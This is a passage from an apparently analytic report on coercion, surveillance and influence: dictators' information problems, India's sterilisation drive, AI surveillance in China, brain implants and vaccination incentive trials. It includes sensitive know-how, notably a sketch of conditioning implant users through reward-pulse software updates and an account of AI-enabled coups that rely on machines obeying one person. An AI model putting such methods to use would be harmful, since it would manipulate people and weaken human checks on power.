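Here S is the share of people she expects to side with the opposition. O and G are what she gains from being known as an opponent or a supporter of the government, respectively, and each grows with the size of the corresponding side. Her private view, x, runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely against it), and N is the value she places on being honest about it. The formula leaves out her hopes for a new government because her choice has almost no effect on whether one comes to power.

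Each person has a tipping point, the number of protesters she must see before she joins in. Suppose that in a town of ten people, one will protest alone, two will join once they see two protesters, and the other seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. One person protests and nobody joins. Then the police mistreat the brother of one of the two who need to see two protesters, and she decides that one is enough. Once she joins, there are two protesters, so the next person joins, and soon all ten are in the street, although nine of them would have looked loyal to an observer the day before.

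Kuran gives several examples of well-informed people who failed to foresee revolutions. A CIA study found the shah of Iran's position very secure 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately expected the shah to stay in power. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador told London that the disorder was "nothing serious".

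The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the tipping points in advance. Kuran also chose revolutions known to have surprised people. But the theory does explain why people can find many causes for a revolution afterwards even if they couldn't have predicted it.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the ruler's side of the problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. In December 1989, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He was visibly shocked when it jeered, and four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife.

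*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows that Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't always follow. In its model, people always cheer a popular ruler, and fear sometimes makes them cheer an unpopular one. Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular. If people would cheer an unpopular ruler only 20% of the time, hearing cheers raises that chance to 77%. If a harsher regime makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, cheers raise it only to 43%. The opposition can make the same calculation and may decide to challenge him. He must then choose between mobilising his forces against a threat that may not exist and gambling that the cheers are sincere.

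However, repression also makes mobilising cheaper, because the security forces are already on the payroll. A very repressive ruler therefore mobilises every time and stays in power. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler takes the dangerous gamble at moderate levels of repression, when cheers are no longer a reliable sign of support but mobilising is still expensive. Elections that the ruler partly controls can reduce the danger by revealing some information about his support.

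### East Germany in 1989

Few governments have tried harder than East Germany's to find out what their people thought. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the agency that looked after its files. Together that was about one for every 59 inhabitants, though some of the collaborators lived in West Germany. The informers' targets ranged from organised political activity to privately expressed opinions, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records.

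For a long time the system seemed to work. After the uprising of 1953, which Soviet tanks put down, East Germany had no mass protests until 1989. Then, on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen, who held back. By 6 November the crowd had grown to more than 300,000, and three days later the Berlin Wall opened.

This looks like Kuran's town of ten people, with each march showing those at home how many others were willing to protest. But according to the Stasi's files, its officers had reported growing discontent that year, and the country's leaders took little notice. The government therefore had much of the information that Wintrobe's dictator lacks, and it still fell after the marches gave ordinary East Germans information that was new to them.

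The threat had also weakened. Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government this time, so people had good reason to lower their estimate of q, the chance of punishment. The effect of this is hard to separate from that of the growing crowds, because each made the other more important. But the government's 280,000 watchers could not save it when its armed men would not fire.

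### India's sterilisation drive

In June 1975, after a court convicted her of electoral malpractice, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a national emergency and suspended many civil liberties. Her government wanted to slow population growth. It first expanded incentives, offering men money or radios to be sterilised, but too few accepted, and from April 1976 it turned to coercion.

*Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how this worked. The central government gave each state a quota. States could withhold pay and promotions from their employees, including teachers, until they were sterilised or met a quota of their own. Families needed sterilisation certificates to get ration cards, housing, irrigation and public health care. In some places the police used weapons and tear gas. The payments continued throughout, so a man might be paid for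 an operation he had agreed to only to keep his job.

The drive reached nearly twice its official target, with doctors performing 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from 1.5 million the year before. According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, 1.7 million people were sterilised in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year over the previous decade. An official inquiry later recorded nearly 2,000 deaths from botched operations and the sterilisation of 548 unmarried men.

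But the aim was to reduce births, and Singh and Vincent find no evidence in household surveys that the drive lowered fertility. One possible reason is that officials gamed the measure by filling their quotas with men who were not going to have more children anyway.

The government also misjudged the public mood. It had censored the press and jailed its opponents, and when it called an election for March 1977, Gandhi and most observers expected the ruling Congress party to win, according to a history quoted in *India, 1977*. Congress fell from 352 seats at the previous election to 154. Malkin, reporting for *Time* in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, wrote that sterilisation had contributed more than any other issue to Gandhi's defeat. Voters returned her to power in 1980, but Sur (2022), in *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy*, used differences in how the policy was applied and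 found that it sharply reduced Congress's share of the vote in later elections.

The drive damaged voluntary family planning too. Gulhati, in *India's Population Policy*, called it a major setback from which the programme would take some time to recover. The drive also seems to have put parents off vaccinating their children. In *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), Charlotte Pelras and Andréa Renk compared children of the same mothers and villages, and found that vaccination fell substantially where sterilisations had increased most. Their evidence suggested that the cause was a loss of trust rather than a shortage of services.

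*Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021) found that the sterilisation drive still reduced childhood vaccination about four decades later. In the 2015–16 survey, average exposure to the drive lowered the share of recommended vaccinations that children had received by 8.1 percentage points, against an overall average of 32.1%. The health service whose workers had pressed men to be sterilised later offered vaccines, and rumours that vaccines cause infertility still circulate.

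The 8.1-point figure is less certain than the fall soon after the drive. States that sterilised more people may always have differed from the others, so Sur used distance from New Delhi to predict exposure to the drive. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who promoted it, had most influence in the states near the capital. The method works only if distance from Delhi affects vaccination solely through the drive, and northern India differs from the south in many ways, including education and health care. Sur found that distance did not predict sterilisations or vaccination in the same way for the year before the drive, which supports the method but can't rule out every such difference.

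Singh and Vincent also found more violence where the coercion had been most intense. Murders rose by about 17% in those districts compared with others, and the difference lasted until 2006. Reported rapes rose by 33%, though some of that increase may be because more women went to the police. Singh and Vincent suggest that the drive humiliated men and hardened attitudes towards women. Their evidence for the rise in murder is fairly good, because the districts had shown no clear sign of diverging beforehand. Their explanation is more speculative, especially as many of the later offenders were children or not yet born in 1976.

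### People who get used to it

The Indian case suggests that coercion creates lasting resistance, but research in Germany found nearly the opposite. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020. She asked how willing they would be to follow each of five measures, including vaccination and a contact-tracing app, if the government strongly recommended it and if the government enforced it.

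Enforcement lowered average agreement for three of the measures and did not noticeably raise it for the others. For example, 36% fully agreed to use the app if it was voluntary and 18% if it was compulsory, while the share who were completely opposed rose from 22% to 41%. People who distrusted the government objected more to enforcement.

But people who had grown up in East Germany objected less to enforcement. The difference was largest among those old enough to have spent at least 20 years under the old regime. They were less averse to it than West Germans of the same age on every measure except masks, by about 13 to 16% of a standard deviation. Schmelz suggests that they had become used to compulsory vaccination and limits on movement, whereas nobody in either country had grown up with masks.

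The difference is small, and the survey measured agreement, not compliance. Many people will wear a mask because they have to, whatever they think of the rule. People who most disliked the East German state were also more likely to have left for the West, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that coercion always makes people more resistant to control.

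The two countries differed in ways that might matter. East Germans lived for decades with rules that applied to nearly everyone, and compulsory vaccination protected their children. Indian men faced a sudden, often illegal campaign that permanently altered their bodies. It is plausible that people come to accept predictable compulsion but remember an assault, though two cases can't establish this.

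### Fewer killings, more control of information

Many rulers now seem to avoid open terror. *Spin Dictators* (2022), by the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, classifies autocrats by their records on political killings, political prisoners, elections and the media. The share of "fear dictators", who rule through open violence, fell from 60% among autocrats who took power in the 1970s to less than 10% among those who took power in the 2000s. The share of "spin dictators", who rely on manipulating information and pretend to be democrats, rose from 13% to 53%. The rest were mixed cases.

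Counting political killings may understate coercion. In deterrence theory, a threat works best when nobody tests it, so a ruler whom everyone fears may not need to kill anybody. Guriev and Treisman partly answer this objection by also comparing leaders' speeches. They found that the newer autocrats talk less about violence and enemies and sound more like democratic politicians, whereas a ruler who relied on fear would want people to hear the threat. But the newer autocrats can still frighten critics with tax inspections, lawsuits and dismissals, which do not add to the count of killings.

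The trend can also reverse. Guriev and Treisman treat Vladimir Putin as a spin dictator who went back to ruling by fear, and Russia has jailed many critics of its invasion of Ukraine. They class Xi Jinping's China as an older system of rule by fear with digital tools, not as a spin dictatorship.

Rulers can also combine repression with control of information. Gehlbach and colleagues find that controlling information can replace repression or make more of it worthwhile, depending on how easy it is to build up the security forces. They also cite work showing that repressing the most sceptical citizens can make propaganda more effective, since it then only has to convince the others.

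### What AI changes

If the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does, AI can help a coercer most by raising the chance of catching those who disobey. This used to take an enormous number of watchers. At the Stasi's ratio of one watcher to 59 inhabitants, China would need about 24 million. With software, far fewer people can now search camera footage, messages and payments.

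The best early evidence that this works comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues matched reports of unrest in China with government purchasing records. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. Since authorities buy it where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, because more people protest when it is good. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

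The study doesn't show how many people the technology kept at home, or whether they were any happier with the government. Places that bought cameras may also have improved their policing in other ways. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that when Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance, they spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. A government that can tell its opponents from everyone else has less need to keep the whole population reasonably content.

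Using AI to work out what people think from what they write and buy may not solve the dictator's dilemma, because people who know that software is reading their messages have another reason to hide their views. The political scientist Eddie Yang has argued that this self-censorship also damages the software, because a system trained on the words of frightened people learns little about what they believe. In tests on Chinese social media, Yang found that AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and that it got worse in a crisis, when people began to say what they meant. Cameras have less of this problem, since a person's face is the same whatever she thinks.

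Coercion takes people to make arrests as well as surveillance, and rulers have fallen because the people they relied on refused to act. Security forces held back in Leipzig, and the Romanian army changed sides the day after Ceauşescu's speech. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a related "punisher's dilemma": the greater the danger to a ruler, the more the ruler must pay the enforcers, perhaps so much that nobody believes the ruler's threats to punish.

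Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would need far less cooperation from people who might refuse, and could have the machines built to obey one person. This is a forecast, so there is no effect to measure yet. In the example of the 100 people, authorities who could punish only ten might face 36 refusers if people expected resistance, but authorities with enough machines to punish all 100 would get complete obedience whatever people expected, and would not need to know what anyone thought.

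Arresting a crowd is much harder to automate than recognising one, and for now people still do most of the work. Machines that took it over would need engineers to maintain and update them. A ruler might then depend on a few dozen technicians instead of thousands of soldiers. The technicians could also refuse, but they would be much easier to watch and pay.

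## Could brain implants control behaviour, and on what scale?

Someone who pays, persuades or threatens people still leaves the decision to them, whereas a brain implant might act on the decision itself. Popular accounts of mind control combine four separate abilities: reading signals from the brain, causing a movement, changing someone's mood or motivation, and installing a particular belief or intention. Doctors can already read signals and cause movements fairly reliably. They can also change moods, though often unpredictably or by accident. Nobody has installed a chosen belief in a person.

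### Reading signals

A reading implant picks up the electrical activity of nerve cells. Software learns which patterns occur when the user tries to move a hand, then turns similar patterns into cursor movements. Some devices also decode speech from this activity. The American company Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman whose illness has left her barely able to speak, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company also found distinct patterns for words she tried to say and words she only imagined saying.

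An implant that only reads brain activity changes none of the terms in the woman's decision about vaccination. It could still help someone trying to influence her in another way, for example by showing whether an argument held her attention or a threat frightened her. It is unclear how much this would help, since personal information made chatbots hardly any more persuasive.

### Causing a movement

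Other implants send current into the brain. Robert Bartholow made a patient's muscles contract this way in 1874, according to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*. In the 1950s and 1960s José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, implanted electrodes in about 25 people, most of whom had schizophrenia or epilepsy. *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005) describes a patient whose fist clenched under stimulation even when he tried to resist. "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. When stimulation turned another patient's head from side to side, he insisted that he was looking for his slippers.

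Delgado's most famous demonstration took place on a ranch in Córdoba, Spain, in 1963 or 1964 (accounts differ). He stood in a bullring with a cape in one hand and a radio transmitter in the other. When a bull named Lucero charged to within two or three metres of him, he pressed a button and the bull stopped. Delgado said the current had reduced the bull's aggression as well as affecting its movement.

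Elliot Valenstein, who also studied brain stimulation, disagreed. He thought the current had probably interrupted the bull's movements in general (Schleim, 2021, *Neurorights in History*). Delgado's own account in a bullfighting encyclopedia, partly translated in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls* (Marzullo, 2017), supports this. The electrodes were in the caudate nucleus and the thalamus, which both help to control movement. Stimulating these areas also made a bull stop chewing while it was eating. A second bull, Cayetano, walked in circles to the left or right, depending on which side of the brain Delgado stimulated. Lucero charged again as soon as the current stopped.

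In Delgado's favour, he wrote that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes. But he published no counts, and apparently never examined the brains to see where the electrodes had ended up. In *Peter Snyder about Jose Delgado*, an interview on the Stimulating Brains podcast, Snyder, whose father took over Delgado's laboratory, adds that other researchers had already made cats stop or turn by stimulating the caudate nucleus. The bull experiment therefore shows that stimulation can halt an action, which falls well short of choosing what an animal does next.

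### Changing mood and motivation

Delgado changed people's emotions by stimulating their brains. In one experiment, a young woman with epilepsy was singing and playing the guitar when he stimulated her amygdala, an area involved in fear and anger. Seven seconds later she threw the guitar away and attacked the wall. The same thing happened on another day. However, Delgado said that stimulation could raise or lower aggression but not direct it at a chosen target. He also limited his work on people because results varied between patients and even within the same patient.

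Talwar, Xu, Hawley and colleagues (2002), in *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, got much finer control by training rats to follow cues delivered to the brain. They fitted five rats with electrodes and radio backpacks. A pulse to the area that processes touch from the whiskers signalled which way to turn, and a correct turn was rewarded with a pulse to the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system. Once the rats were trained, an operator up to 500 metres away could steer them through pipes and mazes. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that the rats also crossed piles of rubble and entered brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid.

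In this report's terms, the experiment used an incentive delivered inside the brain, although it looks like remote control. A rat that ignored the signal got no reward pulse and was no worse off. Sanjiv Talwar told the reporter Clarke, in *Here come the Ratbots*, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts." But the reward can be extremely strong. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, some rats that had only an hour a day to press levers for food or for stimulation chose stimulation until they starved. In 1986, doctors described a woman who stimulated herself all day with an electrode implanted for chronic pain, neglecting her hygiene and her family.

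Delgado also tried punishment. He programmed an implant in a chimpanzee named Paddy to produce an unpleasant sensation whenever it detected a certain signal from her amygdala. The device ran without a human operator. The signal became 50% less frequent within two hours and 99% less frequent within six days. The punishment also made Paddy quieter, less attentive and less motivated.

Optogenetics is more selective than an electrode, which stimulates all kinds of cells around it. Researchers add a gene to one type of nerve cell so that it responds to light, which they deliver through a thin fibre. Wenfei Han and colleagues (2017) used this method on cells in the amygdala that control hunting. Mice chased and bit crickets, and even sticks and bottle caps, while the light was on, and lost interest when it went off. They didn't attack other mice, so the light had triggered hunting rather than general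 aggression. Using this method to change a person's motives would require gene therapy as well as surgery.

Most of the evidence in people comes from deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered device in the chest sends pulses through wires deep into the brain. Most patients have Parkinson's disease, and the pulses relieve their tremor and stiffness but sometimes also affect mood. Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues (1999) described a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression who began to cry and talk of not wanting to live soon after doctors turned on one of the electrical contacts in her brain. She recovered within 90 seconds after they turned it off.

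Stimulation can also affect self-control. People usually slow down when two options are almost equally good, but Michael Frank and colleagues (2007) found that Parkinson's patients failed to do so while their stimulators were on. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a man who was manic with his stimulator on and bedridden with it off. Doctors turned it off so that he could think clearly about what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

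Doctors have been less successful at producing the mood they want. In a trial of 90 severely depressed patients, published by Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues in 2017, 20% of those who received stimulation had responded after six months, compared with 17% of those whose devices were off. Individual patients have done much better in other studies, so the trial may have used the wrong target or settings for many of its patients. An influencer would also have to find the right target and settings for each person.

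### Installing a belief or an intention

Brain stimulation can change a specific preference by accident. A Dutch man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs, an effect no doctor could have chosen in advance. The passion faded whenever the stimulator's battery ran down.

An experiment on mice by Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues (2013) is the closest anyone has come to deliberately installing a belief. They used a genetic method to mark the nerve cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. Later, in a different box, they switched on the marked cells with light while giving the mouse electric shocks. When they put it back in the first box, it froze, as if it had received the shocks there. The researchers didn't need to know how a brain represents a box, because their method marked whichever cells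 were active when the mouse explored it.

That false memory amounted to "this place is dangerous". A belief that a minister is honest presumably depends on many more cells, in a different pattern in each person. Marking those cells would again require gene therapy.

Intentions have proved slightly easier to produce. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients felt an urge to move a hand, arm or foot, and with more current some believed they had moved when they hadn't. Such urges are intentions of the simplest kind. Discover's *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control* reports that Delgado himself said stimulation could not produce specific thoughts or make people carry out complex tasks. No research published since has shown that it can do either in people.

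### Who has an implant in late 2026

The newest implants attract most of the attention, but nearly all of them only record.

| Developer | People with the implant | Use | Stimulates the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink (US) | More than 30 | Controlling computers and other devices | No |
| Neuracle (China) | At least 37 | Grasping with an inflatable glove | No |
| Synchron (US) | 10 with the first version | Controlling computers and other devices | No |
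| CorTec (Germany) | 2 by February 2026 | Recovering arm movement after a stroke | Yes |
| Paradromics (US) | At least 1 | Speech and text | No |

In November 2026, American regulators allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, to begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before approval. Neuralink's software translates brain activity associated with movement into commands, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

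China approved Neuracle's implant, NEO, in March 2026, making it the first invasive device of this kind on the market anywhere. It sits outside the membrane that covers the brain. Surgeons had already implanted it in 36 people in trials, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant*. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial one on 13 July. Two other Chinese companies are mentioned in ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026): StairMed, which has taken part in a trial, and NeuroXess, which is building a factory.

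The table adds up to about 80 people, but the true total is somewhat higher because it omits the Chinese companies' trials and the few people with Synchron's second version. CorTec's device is the exception among the new implants. Ta Nea's *Εμφύτευμα τσιπ στον εγκέφαλο* (2026) reports that it continuously records brain activity and responds with targeted stimulation, in the hope of helping the brain reorganise itself after a stroke.

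More devices that stimulate the brain are in development. Neuralink is waiting for approval to test one that would give blind people some vision. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), the company also received a patent on 17 November 2026 for a layer of lab-grown nerve cells that would grow into the brain and respond to light. Using these cells could eventually make it unnecessary to alter the patient's own, but a patent doesn't show that the device works.

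### Methods without surgery

Headsets can read some brain signals through the skull. *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026), from the headset maker Kandu, reports a trial in which stroke patients wore a headset that detected when they meant to move a weak hand. A motorised handpiece then moved the hand for them. After 12 weeks, 55.5% had made a worthwhile recovery, compared with 9.6% of patients who did ordinary exercises at home.

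Focused ultrasound can reach deep areas of the brain. Doctors use it at high intensity to treat tremor by destroying tissue, but at low intensity it temporarily makes nerve cells more or less active. Jan Kubanek and colleagues (2020) aimed it at an area that controls eye movements in macaques, and the animals became more likely to look at a target on one side. In a trial at West Virginia University, eight people with drug addictions reported much less craving after ultrasound to a reward area, but the trial had no control group.

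These methods avoid surgery but still require the person to cooperate. An ultrasound device has to sit against the head, and doctors usually aim it using a scan of that person's brain. Delgado, who built magnetic stimulators later in his career, dismissed the idea of influencing a passer-by from across the street as science fiction because their pulses quickly lose power and precision with distance.

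### A million implants

A government that wanted implants in 1% of a country of 100 million people would need a million operations. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Neuralink had implanted three people by the end of 2024 and 21 by late January 2026, a rate of about 17 a year. At that rate, a million operations would take nearly 60,000 years.

Deep brain stimulation is a fairer comparison because it is an established treatment and does stimulate the brain. Horgan counted more than 30,000 patients with movement disorders who had the implants in 2005, and a 2019 review led by Andres Lozano put the total number of people with them at more than 160,000. The increase averages roughly 9,300 people a year worldwide, and implanting a million people at that rate would take more than a century.

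These rates reflect demand and regulation as well as difficulty, and they could rise quickly. Musk said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would start high-volume production and move to almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. By late November, however, the company still had only 30-odd participants. Synchron threads its device into the brain through a vein in the neck. In its first American trial this took a median of 20 minutes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*.

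A million operations over ten years would mean 100,000 a year, which 200 teams could do if each did two a day for 250 days a year. India's sterilisation drive shows that a determined government can organise far more operations than that in a year, although sterilisation is much simpler than brain surgery.

Maintenance might be a bigger burden than the initial surgery. The batteries in many deep brain stimulators last about four years. With a million implants, replacing them would take 250,000 operations a year, two and a half times the rate of the original implantations. Rechargeable devices avoid this, but the target could end the influence by not charging them. Wires can also fail. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that Synchron paused its latest trial over a fault in the cable that carries signals from its implant. In Neuralink's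 first patient, several electrode threads slipped out of the brain within weeks, and he lost control of his computer cursor until the company changed its software.

Calibration is harder still, because nobody knows what stimulation would make someone vote for a particular party, and a specialist couldn't see whether the settings had worked. A doctor treating tremor, by contrast, can adjust the current and watch the hand stop shaking. If specialists knew what to look for, the labour would be manageable. At ten hours each, a million devices would take 10 million hours to set up, which about 625 specialists could do in ten years.

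One person's stimulation settings wouldn't suit everyone, for reasons that Valenstein listed and Schleim summarises. Surgeons can't place electrodes with perfect precision, and brains differ. Responses also depend on a person's character, history and situation, and they change as the brain learns. AI could continuously adjust the settings for each person, but it would still need a measure of success. When a user controls a cursor through an implant, they supply that measure by trying to hit a target.

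Implants would also be expensive. If each one cost $30,000, which is plausible for brain surgery, implanting a million people would cost $30 billion. For the same money, the government could pay each of those people $3,000 a year for ten years to do what it wanted.

### Voluntary adoption and software updates

All this assumes that the influencer has to pay for the implants and get people to accept them. But people might buy implants for their own benefit, and whoever controls the software could then influence the buyers. Schleim notes that Delgado expected something similar, in that he thought medical uses would justify developing the devices and society at large would adopt them once they worked reliably.

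Some evidence already supports parts of this argument. Well over 100,000 people have accepted a brain stimulator because it helps them, and Leentjens's patient kept his even though it made him manic. Neuralink's repair of its first implant shows that a company can change what a device does long after the surgery. Companies also plan uses beyond paralysis. Paradromics says its system will eventually provide direct interaction with AI and treatments for mental health. In ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026), industry observers describe uses in education and everyday life.

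But widespread adoption could take a long time even if a device works well. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, went on sale in the United States in the 1980s and took until about 2022 to reach a million worldwide. Healthy people would presumably want a large benefit before agreeing to brain surgery, especially if a headset or a phone offered most of the same benefit.

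The devices people bought would also have to be able to influence them. Software can't move an electrode from a brain area that controls the hand to one that affects motivation. Today's implants for reading brain activity are therefore poor tools for steering behaviour, although a company could still choose what their users see on a screen, as it can with anyone who owns a phone. People with stimulators for depression, addiction or obsessive-compulsive disorder are more vulnerable, because their electrodes are already in areas that affect mood or reward.

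For those people, the most plausible method is the one that worked on rats. A company wouldn't need to know how the brain represents a product or a politician. It could deliver a small pulse of reward whenever the user opened a particular app or read a particular kind of news, so that the user learned to do it more often. A software update would bring this to every user at once. If a million people had such devices and the pulses raised the share who did something by 1 percentage point, 10,000 more people would do it. The 1 point is only an illustration, because nobody has measured such an effect. Laws protecting brain data and mental integrity might also stop a company from trying.

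A trial could test this with volunteers who already have stimulators in reward areas. Researchers would choose a harmless everyday action in advance, such as taking the stairs, and deliver pulses whenever a randomly chosen half of the volunteers did it. The others would get the same number of pulses at random times. If the first group took the stairs much more often for months and couldn't say why, that would be evidence that updates can influence behaviour. The possible scale would depend on whether the same settings worked in new patients without long adjustment, and whether healthy people had begun to buy implants that stimulate. The devices in the table are all for people with paralysis, lost speech or the effects of a stroke.

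## Which route worked best when several were tried on the same behaviour?

In 2021, governments used messages, money and restrictions to try to get people vaccinated against COVID-19, and health services recorded who was vaccinated and when. Researchers could therefore compare how three of the four routes affected the same behaviour.

### Payments and messages in Sweden

In *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues tested payments and psychological nudges in the same trial. They surveyed 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49 as the vaccine became available to each age group, and randomly assigned them to groups. One group could earn 200 kronor, about $24, by having a first dose within 30 days. Of the three nudge groups, one listed four people who would benefit from their vaccination, another wrote down arguments that might convince someone else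 to get vaccinated, and the third took a quiz with facts about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. The control group got only reminders. Sweden's public health agency then matched the participants to its vaccination records.

In the control group, 71.6% got vaccinated within 30 days. The payment raised this by 4.2 percentage points. The three nudges together raised it by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, and none of them had a detectable effect on its own. Writing down arguments raised the share of people who said they would get vaccinated by 2.7 points, but most of that increase did not lead to vaccinations.

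A few minutes of survey questions is a weak form of propaganda, so the trial doesn't show how a long campaign or a conversation with a chatbot would have compared with the $24 payment.

### The cost of an extra vaccination

Each extra vaccination cost about $433, far more than the $24 payment, because most people who collected the money would have been vaccinated anyway. Out of every 100 people offered the payment, 75.8 were vaccinated and paid, at a total cost of $1,819, but only 4.2 of them came because of the money. The effect's margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 7 percentage points, so the true cost could be anywhere from about $270 to $1,400.

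Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that such a payment moves money from the government to its citizens, so the country as a whole does not lose it. The influencer still has to provide the money, though.

The same 200-kronor payment had a much larger effect the next year. *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, of 5,324 Swedes who had already had two doses and could get a booster. Only 32.3% of the control group had the booster within 30 days, and the payment, by then worth about $20, raised uptake by 13.0 percentage points. By the same calculation, each extra booster cost about $70.

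The researchers think the difference comes from the setting. Swedes had been under strong public pressure to have the first two doses, so few people were left who might be persuaded by money. But there were no restrictions on people without a booster. The people in the second trial who hadn't had one had also accepted the vaccine twice before, so many of them had presumably just not got round to it.

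The researchers in this second trial could follow the records for 22 months, which also makes it unusually good evidence on whether the effect lasted. The payment group was still 8.6 points ahead at the end. About a third of the initial effect came from people who would have had the booster later anyway, and the rest lasted. Counting only the lasting part, each extra booster cost about $105. Promising to give the $20 to charity instead added 4.7 points in the first month but almost nothing by 22 months.

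### Looking for harm

*Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) studied participants from the first Swedish trial and found that the payment group was no less likely to have the second or third dose, for which nobody offered any money. Its members did not trust vaccine providers less or feel less moral duty to get vaccinated, and they were no more likely to say they had felt forced. For all 21 outcomes, the researchers could rule out harm larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect. Many critics of such payments had expected crowding out, and feared that people would refuse later doses without money or lose trust in the vaccine.

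Payments worked less well in a German trial. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, studied all 41,548 adults in a mid-sized city and found that payments had no direct effect on uptake of any of the doses. People who lived with someone in the payment group were less likely to get a booster than people in the control group, perhaps because they were waiting for an offer of their own. In the Swedish booster trial, by contrast, payments made participants' partners more likely to get the vaccine. It's hard to say which result is more typical.

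The size of a payment doesn't predict its effect very well either. *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* (2023) reports a trial with 6,963 people in rural Ghana. Some villages saw a video offering 20 or 60 cedis for getting vaccinated. The offers raised verified vaccination by 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 10.2), and the smaller offer had the larger effect. In a Nigerian study of tetanus vaccination, uptake rose with the payment, from 55% for a token 5 naira to 76% for 300 and 86% for 800. Schwalbe, Hanbali and colleagues (2022), in *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, explain that the Nigerian payments worked when they were large enough to cover the cost of getting to the clinic.

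### Text messages in California

Messages did better in Los Angeles, where they reached people who had just become eligible for the vaccine. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 93,354 patients of UCLA Health, a network of hospitals and clinics. Their average age was 73. The day after their invitation, four fifths of them got a text message with a link for booking an appointment. Among the others, 13.9% had a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks. The text raised this by 3.6 percentage points.

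Some of those patients would otherwise have been vaccinated somewhere else. When vaccinations at any location are counted, the text added 2.1 percentage points to a rate of 31.9%. Wording that told patients to claim "your dose" helped a little more, but a two-minute video correcting common misconceptions had no detectable effect. The text also worked better on patients who had recently had a flu vaccine. It seems to have reminded willing people and saved them the trouble of finding the booking page, without persuading many others.

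If each text cost two cents, an extra vaccination would cost about $1, compared with $433 for the first Swedish payment. But sending more texts wouldn't keep producing vaccinations at that price. At UCLA Health, a second text, sent to patients who hadn't booked after a week, added only 1.1 points, and by four weeks it had no detectable effect on vaccinations overall.

*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a much larger trial, with more than 3.66 million customers of an American pharmacy chain. Text reminders raised booster uptake by 1.05 percentage points within 30 days. Also offering some customers a free taxi ride to the pharmacy and back had no measurable further effect, though both experts and the public had expected it to help a good deal.

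Payments don't always work better than messages. In a trial with nearly 58,000 patients of a county health system in northern California, reminders raised booster uptake by 0.86 percentage points within two weeks, and adding $25 made no further difference. In the Swedish study, by contrast, a similar payment for a similar act worked better than messages.

### Lotteries and imaginary money

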